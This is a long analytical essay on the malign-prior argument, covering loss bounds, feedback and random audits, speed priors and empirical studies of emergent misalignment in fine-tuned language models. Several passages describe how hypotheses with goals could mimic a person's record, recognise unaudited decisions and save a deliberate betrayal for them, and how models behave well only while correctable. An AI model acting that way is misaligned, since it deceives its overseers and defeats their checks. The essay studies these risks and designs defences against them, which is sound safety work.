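The operator cannot correct the forecast afterwards, because she cannot tell from the 98.9% how much of it comes from simulations. She would need the separate forecast and weight for each hypothesis. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay suggested designing an Oracle whose only goal is to give accurate answers to its makers in the real universe. This requires a definition of "real" that the predictor can use. The programs in the universal prior are not labelled as real or simulated, and a rule that discarded every program containing a simulated Ana might also discard our own universe, if somebody here simulates her one day.

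The weights also have to come from somebody's values. A power grid's operator can supply them, because a blackout for ten million people is clearly worse than one for ten. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the AI's goal is whatever the predicted person eventually outputs. An AI that already knew this goal could use it to discount the simulations. But the AI has to predict the person to learn the goal, and the simulators can interfere with that prediction before the AI has any values to set the weights.

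## Testing the model against recorded behaviour

The operator cannot tell from a forecast how much simulating agents have influenced it, but she can measure how well the model has predicted Ana so far. If a predictor averages over many hypotheses, including the true one, its total error can exceed the true hypothesis's by only a limited amount, however many questions it answers. But one harmful answer at a well-chosen moment adds little to that total, so this limit does not rule it out.

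### How much accuracy a mixture can lose

A common measure of accuracy is log loss, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to the answer Ana chose. The loss is 0.0145 bits if p was 99%, one bit if it was 50%, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

A predictor that averages hypotheses according to their weights is called a mixture. Suppose hypothesis 1 has a prior of w₁ and gives all of Ana's recorded answers together a probability of P₁, and so on for the others. The mixture gives the record a probability of

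P_mix = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

Let T be the true hypothesis and w its prior. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for T: P_mix ≥ w × P_T.
2. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality: −log₂ P_mix ≤ −log₂ P_T + log₂(1/w).
3. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities given to each answer in turn, each calculated after seeing the earlier answers. The logarithm turns this product into a sum of the losses on individual questions.

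Therefore

total log loss of the mixture − total log loss of T ≤ log₂(1/w).

The number of questions does not appear on the right-hand side. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same result for the universal prior, where w is 2^(−ℓ), so the mixture's excess loss stays below ℓ, the length of the program in bits. *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021) gives the exact excess as log₂(P_T / P_mix) when each answer comes with a question. *From SLT to AIT* proves a bound for such question-and-answer pairs without assuming anything about how people choose the questions, so the bound still applies if the grid starts to produce questions unlike those in the record.

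### What the bound means for Ana

In the example from the section on priors, the true hypothesis is 1,600 bits long, so the predictor's total excess loss is at most 1,600 bits. Over a million questions, the true hypothesis itself loses about 80,800 bits because it cannot predict Ana's slips. The predictor's excess loss adds at most 0.0016 bits per question on average. Over ten million questions, the limit would still be 1,600 bits in total, or 0.00016 bits per question.

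The bound also limits the predictor's expected errors. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) uses the inequality 1 − p ≤ −ln p to turn log loss into expected errors. If Ana never slipped, the true hypothesis would predict every answer with certainty, and the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong answers would add up to at most 1,600 × ln 2, or about 1,109.

When Ana sometimes slips, her usual answer has a true probability of 99%. Suppose we count a mistake whenever the predictor gives that answer a probability of less than one half. Each mistake increases the predictor's loss by at least 0.92 bits on average, so the expected total number of mistakes is at most about 1,740.

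*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a bound that accounts for how serious each mistake is, with losses ranging from 0 to 1 for the worst possible outcome. If acting on the true hypothesis would cause no losses, acting on the mixture causes an expected total loss of at most 2 ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. For a weight of 1,600 bits (w = 2^-1600), the bound is about 2,218. If the worst outcome is a blackout across the continent, the bound allows more than two thousand expected blackouts.

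### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that the true hypothesis is in the mixture. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* states this at the start, and Rathmanner and Hutter call it the only restriction on the set of hypotheses. They recommend the smallest set that contains the truth, because unnecessary hypotheses take weight away from the relevant ones. The universal prior includes every computable hypothesis, but the true one may then have a very small weight.

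If the mixture doesn't include the truth, the same algebra can still be used to compare it with any hypothesis it does include. *From SLT to AIT* uses this comparison to analyse a predictor that considers only programs with limited memory and running time. Such a predictor does nearly as well as the best of these programs, but it inherits that program's errors. If the best available model of Ana lost 0.001 bits more per question than the truth, this would add 1,000 bits of loss over a million questions and 10,000 over ten million, so the total extra loss would no longer have a fixed limit.

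Ana's answers must also not depend on the predictor's output in a way that no hypothesis can represent. A reviewer of Xu's essay pointed out that an ideal predictor using the universal prior is not computable, so no program can describe a world that reacts to its forecasts. For example, someone could copy the predictor, look up each forecast and make the opposite happen. The predictor would be wrong every time without violating the bound. Ana's answers may depend on the model's forecast if she sees it first, so the operator should show it to her only after she answers.

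Lastly, the algebra assumes that hypotheses are programs that only output predictions. One participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* who relied on such a bound conceded that real programs could instead try to trick the hardware that runs them.

### Why the bound permits a harmful answer

In the earlier example, the malign hypothesis still has odds of 8 to 1 after matching a million answers. It therefore has eight-ninths of the weight when the operator asks about a dangerous change, and the predictor assigns an 88% probability to approval.

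If the operator then asks Ana, she will almost certainly refuse. The predictor's loss on this question is about 3.1 bits higher than the true hypothesis's loss, which is 0.2% of the 1,600 bits that the bound allows. This is consistent with the theorem, and it barely changes the predictor's average accuracy, too little to notice.

If the predictor learns that Ana refused, the odds move from 8 to 1 in favour of the malign hypothesis to 12 to 1 against it. The predictor would then give approval a probability of only 8% on another question of the same kind. If nobody asks Ana, the odds stay at 8 to 1 and the predictor will recommend the next dangerous change too. Without feedback, the bound does not limit how often the predictor can recommend dangerous changes, because its third step requires each forecast to take account of all earlier answers.

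After the million answers, the posterior weights can serve as priors for the next series of questions. The true hypothesis has one-ninth of the weight, so if Ana's answers keep arriving, the total excess loss on all later questions is at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, which is only just enough for one such betrayal.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a more general version of this bound on future errors. It depends mainly on how many bits it takes to specify the truth once the record is known. They give the example of an image with a complexity of about a million bits that appears repeatedly. The original bound permits a very large number of errors, but the general one permits very few after the predictor has seen the image once. Ana's record helps less, because the malign hypothesis also matches all of it.

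A single malign hypothesis loses most of its weight once Ana's answer exposes it, but others could take its place. If a different one had eight-ninths of the weight each time, the 1,600 bits would allow roughly 500 betrayals, even with feedback after each one. This is an extreme case, because together these hypotheses would need nearly all of the prior weight.

The bound also does not show when the errors will occur, since, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, a bound on the total gives no information about any particular prediction. They show that after a long run of ones, a predictor based on the universal prior assigns a higher probability to a zero when the length of the run is easy to describe. This is because a hypothesis that predicts a change at a round number is shorter than one that predicts a change at an arbitrary number. For example, the predictor gives a zero a higher probability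 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are almost negligible.

Participants in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about whether error bounds protect a predictor. One trusted a predictor with limits on program length and running time because its total error is bounded. A critic replied that hypotheses with goals can also predict very well on average, so they can stay well within the bound and wait as long as they like before making a deliberate error. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how such bounds would rule these hypotheses out. The example of Ana supports the critic, since one betrayal uses only 3.1 bits.

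### Two conditions for an attack

The reviewer who raised the problem of computability had first argued that enough data should remove the danger. In the long run, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world, so simulating agents cannot keep their influence if they deviate from the truth. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* states that predictions eventually become perfect even if someone chose the program behind the data to make prediction difficult. But the reviewer acknowledged that nobody can calculate how much data is enough.

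A reply to the review described two conditions under which malign behaviour remains possible:

- People cannot get feedback on some important decisions.
- Simulating agents in the prior can recognise those decisions.

According to the reply, the malign prior would not matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

The reviewer agreed that the problem was better described as one of feedback, but wanted a broader definition of feedback. In the reviewer's view, people need to be able to tell which answer is correct for every class of question that agents in a hypothesis could recognise, so that they can train the predictor on examples of each class before relying on it. The reply's author objected that people must also find the relevant questions. They could search for them in advance by trying to make the system fail, or wait for them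 to arise in use, but waiting is dangerous if the first failure could be catastrophic.

A longer record does not solve this problem. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expected attackers to design hypotheses that agree with the truth until late in the sequence, after any passive observation had ended.

### Christiano's weak and strong regimes

In his comment on Arbital, Christiano distinguished two versions of the problem by how many errors a belief in simulation causes. In the *weak regime*, the AI makes a few errors, and people can limit the total damage by correcting them. Even then, they must ensure that a few errors cannot do serious harm, which he called a very hard constraint. The same error can occur in every prediction system at once and persist until a person intervenes. He thought more ordinary problems lead to a similar engineering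 requirement.

The *strong regime* is the failure of learning described earlier, in which the AI is so sure it is in a simulation that it may make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano gave 99.999% as an example of such confidence.

The loss bound supports this description. If hypotheses about simulations have 99.999% of the weight and the true hypothesis has the other 0.001%, the excess loss on later questions is at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. If the predictor gets feedback on every question, its expected number of mistakes of the kind counted earlier is at most about 18. It would make 10,000 such mistakes only if it started with a weight of less than about 2^(−9,200) on the true hypothesis, lacked feedback, or failed to update its weights correctly.

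An operator who regularly compares forecasts with Ana's answers should therefore notice the strong regime quickly. The weak regime is harder to test for. If 40 control rooms use copies of the same model, and all face the same storm before anyone has checked a forecast, an error counted once in the calculation can cause 40 failures on the grid.

### Testing on held-out questions

The simplest test is to fit the model to part of the record and compare its predictions with the rest. Suppose the operator holds out 10,000 questions at random. Even a perfect model's predictions would differ from about 100 of Ana's answers, because she makes a mistake on one question in a hundred. The operator can ask Ana to recheck each mismatch and say whether she or the model was wrong.

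If none of them is the model's fault, the operator can be 95% confident that such faults affect fewer than three answers in 10,000. This rules out frequent errors on questions like those in the record and shows that the model has not just memorised the answers it was fitted to. Holding out the most recent year, instead of a random sample, would also test how accurate the model remains when equipment or Ana's habits change.

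A rate of three faults in 10,000 questions would still allow 300 faults in the next million, and the test cannot show which questions they would affect. It also cannot detect a malign hypothesis whose predictions match the whole record.

### Testing rare decisions with delayed answers

A random sample may contain hardly any of the decisions that matter most. The operator can collect these separately, for example by asking the model about changes proposed during severe storms or after several lines have failed. She stores each forecast, waits for Ana's decision, then records that decision and follows it instead of the forecast.

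This removes an attack's first condition for every type of decision the test covers. A malign hypothesis that misleads the operator on storm questions loses most of its weight after one observed refusal, and its forecast does no harm because nobody acted on it. The test can also expose ordinary errors in situations that are rare in the record.

The test works only for situations the operator has thought of or encountered. Simulating agents might also recognise when the operator will wait for Ana's answer, predict that answer correctly, and save their betrayal for a decision where the operator will not wait.

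Long delays add a further risk if the model is already in use elsewhere. If it answers 10,000 questions a day and Ana takes a week to give her verdict on a new type of emergency, the model will answer 70,000 questions before her first correction can affect its weights. The operator could reduce this risk by not using the model for that type of decision until Ana has answered, and by introducing it in one control room before the others.

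### Random audits during real use

The operator can address the second condition by making checked and unchecked questions indistinguishable to the model. The model receives a real question and produces its final forecast before a random draw determines whether the question also goes to Ana. If it does, her answer decides the matter and becomes feedback. Nothing in the question or the way it arrives may reveal the result of the draw. The draw should come from a physical source of noise, since agents who could simulate an ordinary random-number program might predict which questions Ana will see.

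The loss bound limits the predictor's excess loss on audited questions, and random audits extend it to questions that nobody checks. If Ana audits a random 1% of all questions, the expected total excess loss on all questions is at most 100 times that limit. The following table uses the earlier example, in which the true hypothesis has one-ninth of the weight when the audits begin. Wrong answers are the kind of mistake counted earlier.

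| Share of questions audited | Chance that a particular wrong answer goes unchecked | Limit on the expected number of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 34 |
| 1% | 99% | 345 |
| None | 100% | No limit |

Audits of this kind rule out large-scale betrayal. With a 1% audit, the chance that 300 wrong answers all go unchecked is about 5%. The exact limits depend on the weight of the true hypothesis, which nobody could calculate for a real predictor, but auditing a tenth as often always makes them ten times weaker.

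A 1% audit misses a single decisive betrayal 99 times out of 100, and agents who need only one wrong answer might accept those odds. The operator can therefore audit more often where one mistake would be severe, even having Ana decide every irreversible case herself. The operator could also raise the rate at moments that are easy to describe, such as the first storm after Ana stops answering routine questions, because a malign hypothesis can single them out with few bits.

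Audits also require a question that Ana herself can answer. If the operator asks the model what Ana would say after a year of thought, the operator could check the forecast by giving Ana the year, but this loses the time the model was meant to save. If the question is about a situation that will never occur, the operator cannot put Ana in it to check the forecast.

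## Replacing the ideal predictor with one that can be run

The case for malign hypotheses assumes that the predictor uses the universal prior. No computer can calculate that prior, so Ana's operator would have to use a substitute. The substitute might leave out the simulating agents, because their universes take too long to compute. But it might also have a similar, more ordinary problem, which is a learning program inside the predictor with goals of its own.

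No computer, however fast, can run a predictor that learns every pattern a program can produce. If one could, a program could copy the predictor and always print the symbol the predictor rates less likely, producing a pattern it never learns. Sterkenburg (2026) traces this conflict between learning every computable pattern and being computable to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap. A computer can approach the universal prior by running ever more programs for ever longer, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time.

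### Agents who cannot run the prior

The agents in a malign hypothesis face the same limit. They live inside a program, so they cannot calculate the universal prior or exactly simulate a person who consults it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist developed this objection in August 2024, in an essay listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on LessWrong. The agents' behaviour affects the universal prior, but they cannot work out which effects they would like. They can study people who use a computable substitute, but nobody has shown that the agents' behaviour affects that substitute.

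One difficulty is that the agents' simulation may be too slow for them to act on it. Suppose the substitute runs the program that computes the agents' universe. To see what the substitute's user will read, the agents simulate the user, whose predictor runs a copy of the agents' universe. Each layer also contains stars and galaxies irrelevant to the prediction, so the copy runs more slowly than the original. If it runs a thousand times more slowly, the agents don't see the copy reach step 1,000 until step 1,000,000 of their own history. If the predictor reads a channel at step 1,000, it is by then too late for the agents to change what it reads.

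The agents might guess instead of simulating. The predictor will probably read a channel again if it has read it once, but it is much harder to guess which answer would serve the agents at a point in the user's history that their simulation has not reached.

Another difficulty is that people who need answers by a deadline would choose a predictor that favours fast programs. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, so such a predictor would give it little weight. According to nostalgebraist, the agents therefore can't influence the faster predictors that they can understand, and although they can influence the universal prior, they don't understand it well enough to benefit.

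### How much the agents need to understand

One participant replied that influence needs only a rough understanding. An expert advising a government alongside nine others can guess which signals the officials will trust and where the other advisers are weak, without building a copy of the government. A critic answered that the other nine can make the same guesses, so the expert can steer the decision only by guessing better than they do.

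The same participant had accepted that a malign hypothesis must predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains it, but thought such differences in efficiency were common. Almost every problem has algorithms that solve it with very different amounts of computation. A predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time would be safe, because no agent inside it could predict better than the other hypotheses. But engineers rarely build predictors that efficient.

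Nostalgebraist also doubted that one can treat the agents' approximation as exact. The agents' model of the user contains a cruder model of the agents, which contains a still cruder model of the user, and the errors might build up with each layer. The participant pointed to chess programs that calculate some moves ahead and then treat later moves as random, which works quite well.

Another commenter expected any message that depends on the prediction to become random noise, because agents who foresee a prediction can do the opposite, and the only consistent prediction of such behaviour is a random one. The reply was that very few actions may be consistent. If only two out of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the choice between them is open, but the agents have still conveyed 99 bits. The two agreed that settling this required a mathematical model, which neither of them had.

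Defenders of Christiano's argument would therefore have to describe a computable predictor whose users the agents could understand, and show that the agents' program keeps substantial weight in it. Sceptics would have to show that the errors build up until the agents' model is useless, or that every predictor worth using gives such slow programs almost no weight.

### Penalties and limits on running time

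One way to make a predictor more practical is to penalise long computations. A *speed prior* does this, and a simple version gives a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps a weight proportional to

2^(−ℓ) ÷ t.

Each doubling of the running time then costs as much as one extra bit.

*Cut-off induction* sets a hard limit instead. It considers every program of exactly N bits, stops each one after T steps, and gives them all the same starting weight. *From SLT to AIT* explains why this still favours simple programs. A program that needs only ℓ bits can have N − ℓ bits of unused padding, so it appears at least 2^(N−ℓ) times and gets at least 2^(−ℓ) of the total starting weight. If N is 2,000, the 220-bit Load-and-Storm rule appears at least 2^1,780 times, whereas a rule that needs all 2,000 bits may appear only once.

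The invented numbers below compare three programs that predict Ana equally well. Two are the earlier hypotheses, each roughly 1,600 bits long, and the third is a model that describes her decisions without computing a universe.

| Program | Length | Steps | Length plus time penalty | Allowed if T = 10^15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes our universe and finds Ana | 1,600 bits | 10^100 | 1,932 bits | No |
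| Computes the agents' universe, where they simulate ours | 1,597 bits | 10^103 | 1,939 bits | No |
| Models Ana's decisions directly | 1,800 bits | 10^9 | 1,830 bits | Yes |

Under the universal prior, the agents' program outweighs the honest universe by 8 to 1, and the direct model has almost no weight. The time penalty shifts the odds to 125 to 1 against the agents and puts the direct model about 100 bits ahead of both universes. The cut-off removes both universes.

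The time penalty is mild, however, and both universes would outweigh the direct model again if it took 2,000 bits. The agents' program might also need less computation than the honest one, because the honest program has to simulate every galaxy, while agents in a small universe could simulate only Ana's surroundings. If their whole program needed 10^90 steps, its total would fall to 1,896 bits, 36 fewer than the honest universe's total.

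A hard cut-off on running time protects more reliably. One participant in the 2024 discussion noted that any approximation people could run would stop the agents' program before it printed anything, and so would give it a weight of exactly zero. Only someone in a universe with vastly more computing power could run the program to the end and be exposed to its influence.

### When the selected program is itself a learner

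A limit on running time also rules out the most complete honest explanation of Ana's answers. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a critic of cut-off induction pointed out that simulating our universe takes far too much computation to fit within the limit. The predictor then works only because it searches an enormous list of programs and finds one that happens to predict well. The critic thought that program might be another, more efficient learning program with its own prior.

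The commenter who had proposed the cut-off saw no problem with this. They argued that the aim was a computable predictor that works, and that most of science outside particle physics also consists of finding approximations that are easy to compute.

The proponent and the critic disagreed about whether a learner could be the shorter program. The proponent argued that a learner running some program is almost never the shortest way to run that program. The critic answered that a description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than a learner. Both can be right, because a learner can build a model of Ana from her record instead of starting with a finished one.

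Suppose the direct model of Ana takes 1,800 bits in the outer predictor's programming language. A 500-bit learner might have a prior better suited to people, which gives the same model a weight of 2^(−900). The learner's length and its extra loss while it learns then total at most 500 + 900 = 1,400 bits. This is 400 bits less than the direct model's length, so the learner outweighs the direct model by at least 2^400 to 1. Programs in python^10 run ordinary Python for the same reason.

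This calculation assumes that the learner can see Ana's earlier answers. *From SLT to AIT* analyses a predictor that gives each program only the current question and adjusts the programs' weights from outside. A learner inside that predictor could learn from Ana's earlier answers only if the questions contained them.

The critic wanted the predictor to be accurate, generalise well, have no goals, and not issue self-fulfilling forecasts. The proponent relied on the error bounds to ensure this, but the example of Ana showed that the bounds still allow a well-timed betrayal. A learner with goals could also give false forecasts about the results of actions that nobody was likely to take, and no later observation would show that they were false.

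A short learner might still only predict. But if it had goals, it would not need another universe, a hidden channel or a theory about who uses the prior, so most of the objections to Christiano's argument about distant civilisations would not apply to it.

### Christiano's argument about neural networks

In 2020 Christiano argued that neural networks have a "wrong" prior and that this is a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that a network's prior in this sense is its tendency, due to its architecture and training, to fit some functions more readily than others.

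Christiano's reasoning resembles the example of the 500-bit learner. An agent with time to think can improve on its starting prior, for example by discarding every hypothesis under which nobody would exist to ask the question. If describing such an agent takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the simplest explanation of the data may describe the agent and use its prior. Christiano expected two kinds of harm from this.

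The first concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A network could learn to answer them accurately, or it could learn to give whatever answer looks best to the people who judge it. Both policies do equally well on questions people can check, and the second may be simpler because it involves only what people can verify. If the operator asked what Ana would conclude after a year of thought, the model might give the conclusion the operator would find most convincing.

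The other harm comes from goals the system acquires. Many simple goals give it a reason to predict well only while people can still correct it. Christiano was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance that they would matter.

His proposed remedy, called learning the prior, is to make the outer system's prior good enough that no learner inside it could do better. Suppose Ana's record covers ordinary equipment, and the operator needs answers about a new kind. People would first search for a set of notes, Z, that maximises

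log P(Z) + Σ log P(answer | question, Z).

Here P(Z) is how plausible people find the notes, and the sum measures how well people using the notes would predict each answer in the record. People would then use the best notes to answer a random sample of questions about the new equipment, and a network would learn to imitate them. The network would only have to answer more questions of the same kind. People would use their judgement and the notes to apply the lessons of the old equipment to the new.

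To compete with an ordinary network, however, the notes might have to contain everything the network learns. People could not read notes that long, so they would need another model to summarise them. Geoffrey Irving, who studied the technical details, thought the notes would probably end up being a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work.

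### Steps that gradient descent leaves out

Engineers usually train networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Several steps of the malign prior argument have no counterpart in this process.

The universal prior gives every program some weight from the start, including malign ones. Gradient descent keeps one setting of the parameters and moves to nearby settings, so it would have to reach a malign hypothesis step by step. *Proof idea*, a proof sketch from 2025, describes gradient descent as a less compute-intensive approximation to weighing all the settings, but says it cannot learn some patterns that full weighing can. One is parity, for example whether an odd number of switches in a secret group are on. A guess at the group that leaves out one switch is still right only half the time, so there are no small gains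 in accuracy to follow toward the right group. Gradient descent may be unable to reach a model of a universe of simulating agents for a similar reason, since a partial model of that universe would not help predict anything about Ana.

The argument also requires enough computation for life to evolve, which is an enormous amount. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of steps for each answer. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can run for longer by feeding its output back in, but nowhere near 10^100 steps. It could represent distant agents only by reasoning about them in general terms, and Steiner doubted that a predictor could learn what they want that way.

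The exact price of one factor of two per bit has no established counterpart either. *From SLT to AIT* proposes a substitute for networks that start with every parameter setting in some range equally likely:

cost in bits = log₂(volume of all settings ÷ volume of settings that behave like the reference model).

If one part in 2^1,600 of the volume behaves like a good model of Ana, to within a chosen tolerance, the prior penalty for that model is 1,600 bits. Many settings behave alike, much as many padded programs do in cut-off induction. But the bound applies to a learner that weighs all the settings, which gradient descent does not do. The post only conjectures that such a learner and cut-off induction are nearly interchangeable. It predicts exceptions for some architectures and reports that the conjecture has been harder than expected to prove for transformers.

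According to a comment on *Proof idea*, program length may not matter much here. For continuous parameters, the standard limit on total excess loss grows with the number of answers n, roughly as λ log n, where λ depends on the network and the data. If λ were 500, going from one million answers to ten million would add about 1,661 bits to the limit. Program length would affect only a constant part of the limit, and only if somebody built it into the prior.

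*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) explores the hypothesis that transformers come close to the ideal predictor anyway. Even if this is true, Ana's operator may not learn much from it about malign hypotheses. A network could match the ideal predictor on nearly all the data people give it and still assign no weight to slow programs that compute universes.

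A learner with goals is harder to rule out. If two functions agree on the whole record, gradient descent, like the universal prior, cannot use the record to choose between them. Gradient descent could also build such a learner gradually, since each small improvement in the learner's predictions would reduce the error.

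## Checking trained language models for unwanted explanations of their data

Several experiments on trained language models support the claim that a model fitted to text by or about people may settle on an unintended explanation of that text. The explanation may be wrong about who is speaking or whether the situation is real. This is a weaker claim than one about simulating agents, which the experiments so far do not test for. The experiments matter to Ana's operator because two explanations can fit the record equally well, and experiments on real networks can show which one training tends to produce.

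### How accurately models predict people

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a model to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, by training it further on a smaller dataset of 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments, all written out as text.

The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. The average log loss on these participants' choices was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for models specialised for particular tasks. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

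Centaur also did better than Llama on new tasks, but its accuracy varied widely. It remained accurate when the story around a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets. Its training data didn't cover logical reasoning, and there it typically gave a person's answer a probability of only about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. In another test, Centaur took the place of participants who had to predict another player's moves. It predicted human players' moves correctly 64% of the time, but those of an artificial player with matching statistics only 35% of the time. The original participants had shown a similar pattern, so Centaur seems to have learned assumptions that suit people in particular.

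Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur predicts well but raises theoretical concerns about treating this as a sign that it works like human cognition. Binz and colleagues have some evidence beyond behaviour, since Centaur's internal activity predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did. But this resemblance does not show what Centaur would predict in situations unlike any in its data.

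Replacing Ana requires a model of one particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to build such models for 1,052 adults in the United States. Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model information about one person at a time and instructed it to imitate that person. The revised version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

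Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent each person's answers are over time. The survey figures below come from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, excluding questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
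| Most common answer, or average choice, in the sample | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites an earlier figure from this research, which found that simulations based on interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. By the same calculation, the revised figures give 87% for interviews alone and 92% for interviews and surveys together. Always choosing the most common answer would score 75%, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound.

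In the games, extra information about a person did not help. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This gives Ana's operator a reason to record her real decisions, because a model that reproduces her opinions about safety could still mispredict what she does when a line is failing.

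Park and colleagues also checked whom the simulations resembled. A simulation based on demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, of no particular person, 75% of the time. When the simulation was based on interviews and surveys, agreement with the real person rose to 73% and agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64%. The model's default explanation was therefore a generic respondent, and a richer record moved it towards the individual. The record could correct the model because the generic respondent and the real person give different answers. A malign hypothesis would match the real person's answers throughout the record, so the record could not correct it in this way.

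A model may also learn features of its dataset that aren't features of people. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), models of people who chat with AI systems predicted best on conversations from the collection they were trained on. The easier it was to tell two collections apart, the worse the models transferred between them, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for two families of models. Low error on one collection may be partly due to formulaic messages written by paid workers. A model of Ana could learn patterns specific to one control room's logging software and lose accuracy when the operator installs the model elsewhere.

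### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour could change its behaviour far more broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, which the users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't warn about. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

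Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and trained separate models on each kind of answer. They asked the models 44 questions, including how to make money quickly, and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice about any one of the subjects led to broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training.

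Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment with four models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code with the same settings. The original and both copies then answered each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
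|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every model's score by at least 25 points. The two Qwen models also lost 11 and 5 points after training on secure code, so part of their decline probably comes from fine-tuning itself.

### Why training might favour a hostile speaker

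At least two hypotheses fit the insecure-code dataset. The speaker could be a helpful assistant who happens to write unsafe code, or someone who means harm in general. Both predict the same code, so which one the model favors depends on their starting weights, as with Load and Load-and-Storm on calm days. In a fine-tuned model, these weights come largely from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

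Wang and colleagues found evidence for the second hypothesis in the models' internal activity. They used a tool that splits this activity into millions of features and looked for features that had become more active after training on bad advice. The most important one appears to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made such answers less common. The written reasoning of some models also included references to taking on a "bad boy persona".

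Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers and gives it no examples to copy. Rewarding wrong answers again led to broad misalignment, even though each reward was just a number and carried little information. They infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Reusing an existing villainous character may be simpler than constructing a new one who is harmful only when writing code, much as python^10 programs save space by running ordinary Python.

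Other studies point to the influence of pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of persona features in four openly available models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. When they strengthened single features in an ordinary model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that fitted the data about as well and behaved better.

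These results show that a network can adopt an explanation that includes a hostile character even when a harmless explanation also fits the data. But the character is a familiar type from human writing, and it doesn't work out who relies on the model's predictions. It also reveals itself as soon as someone asks a suitable question, whereas simulating agents would wait before revealing themselves.

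The model's response to harmful text also depends on whose text it appears to be. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that put the same harmful answers in a model's prompt in two ways, without any training. Human raters judged 26.3% of the model's later answers broadly misaligned when harmful sports advice appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with 1.3% when the same advice appeared as a document.

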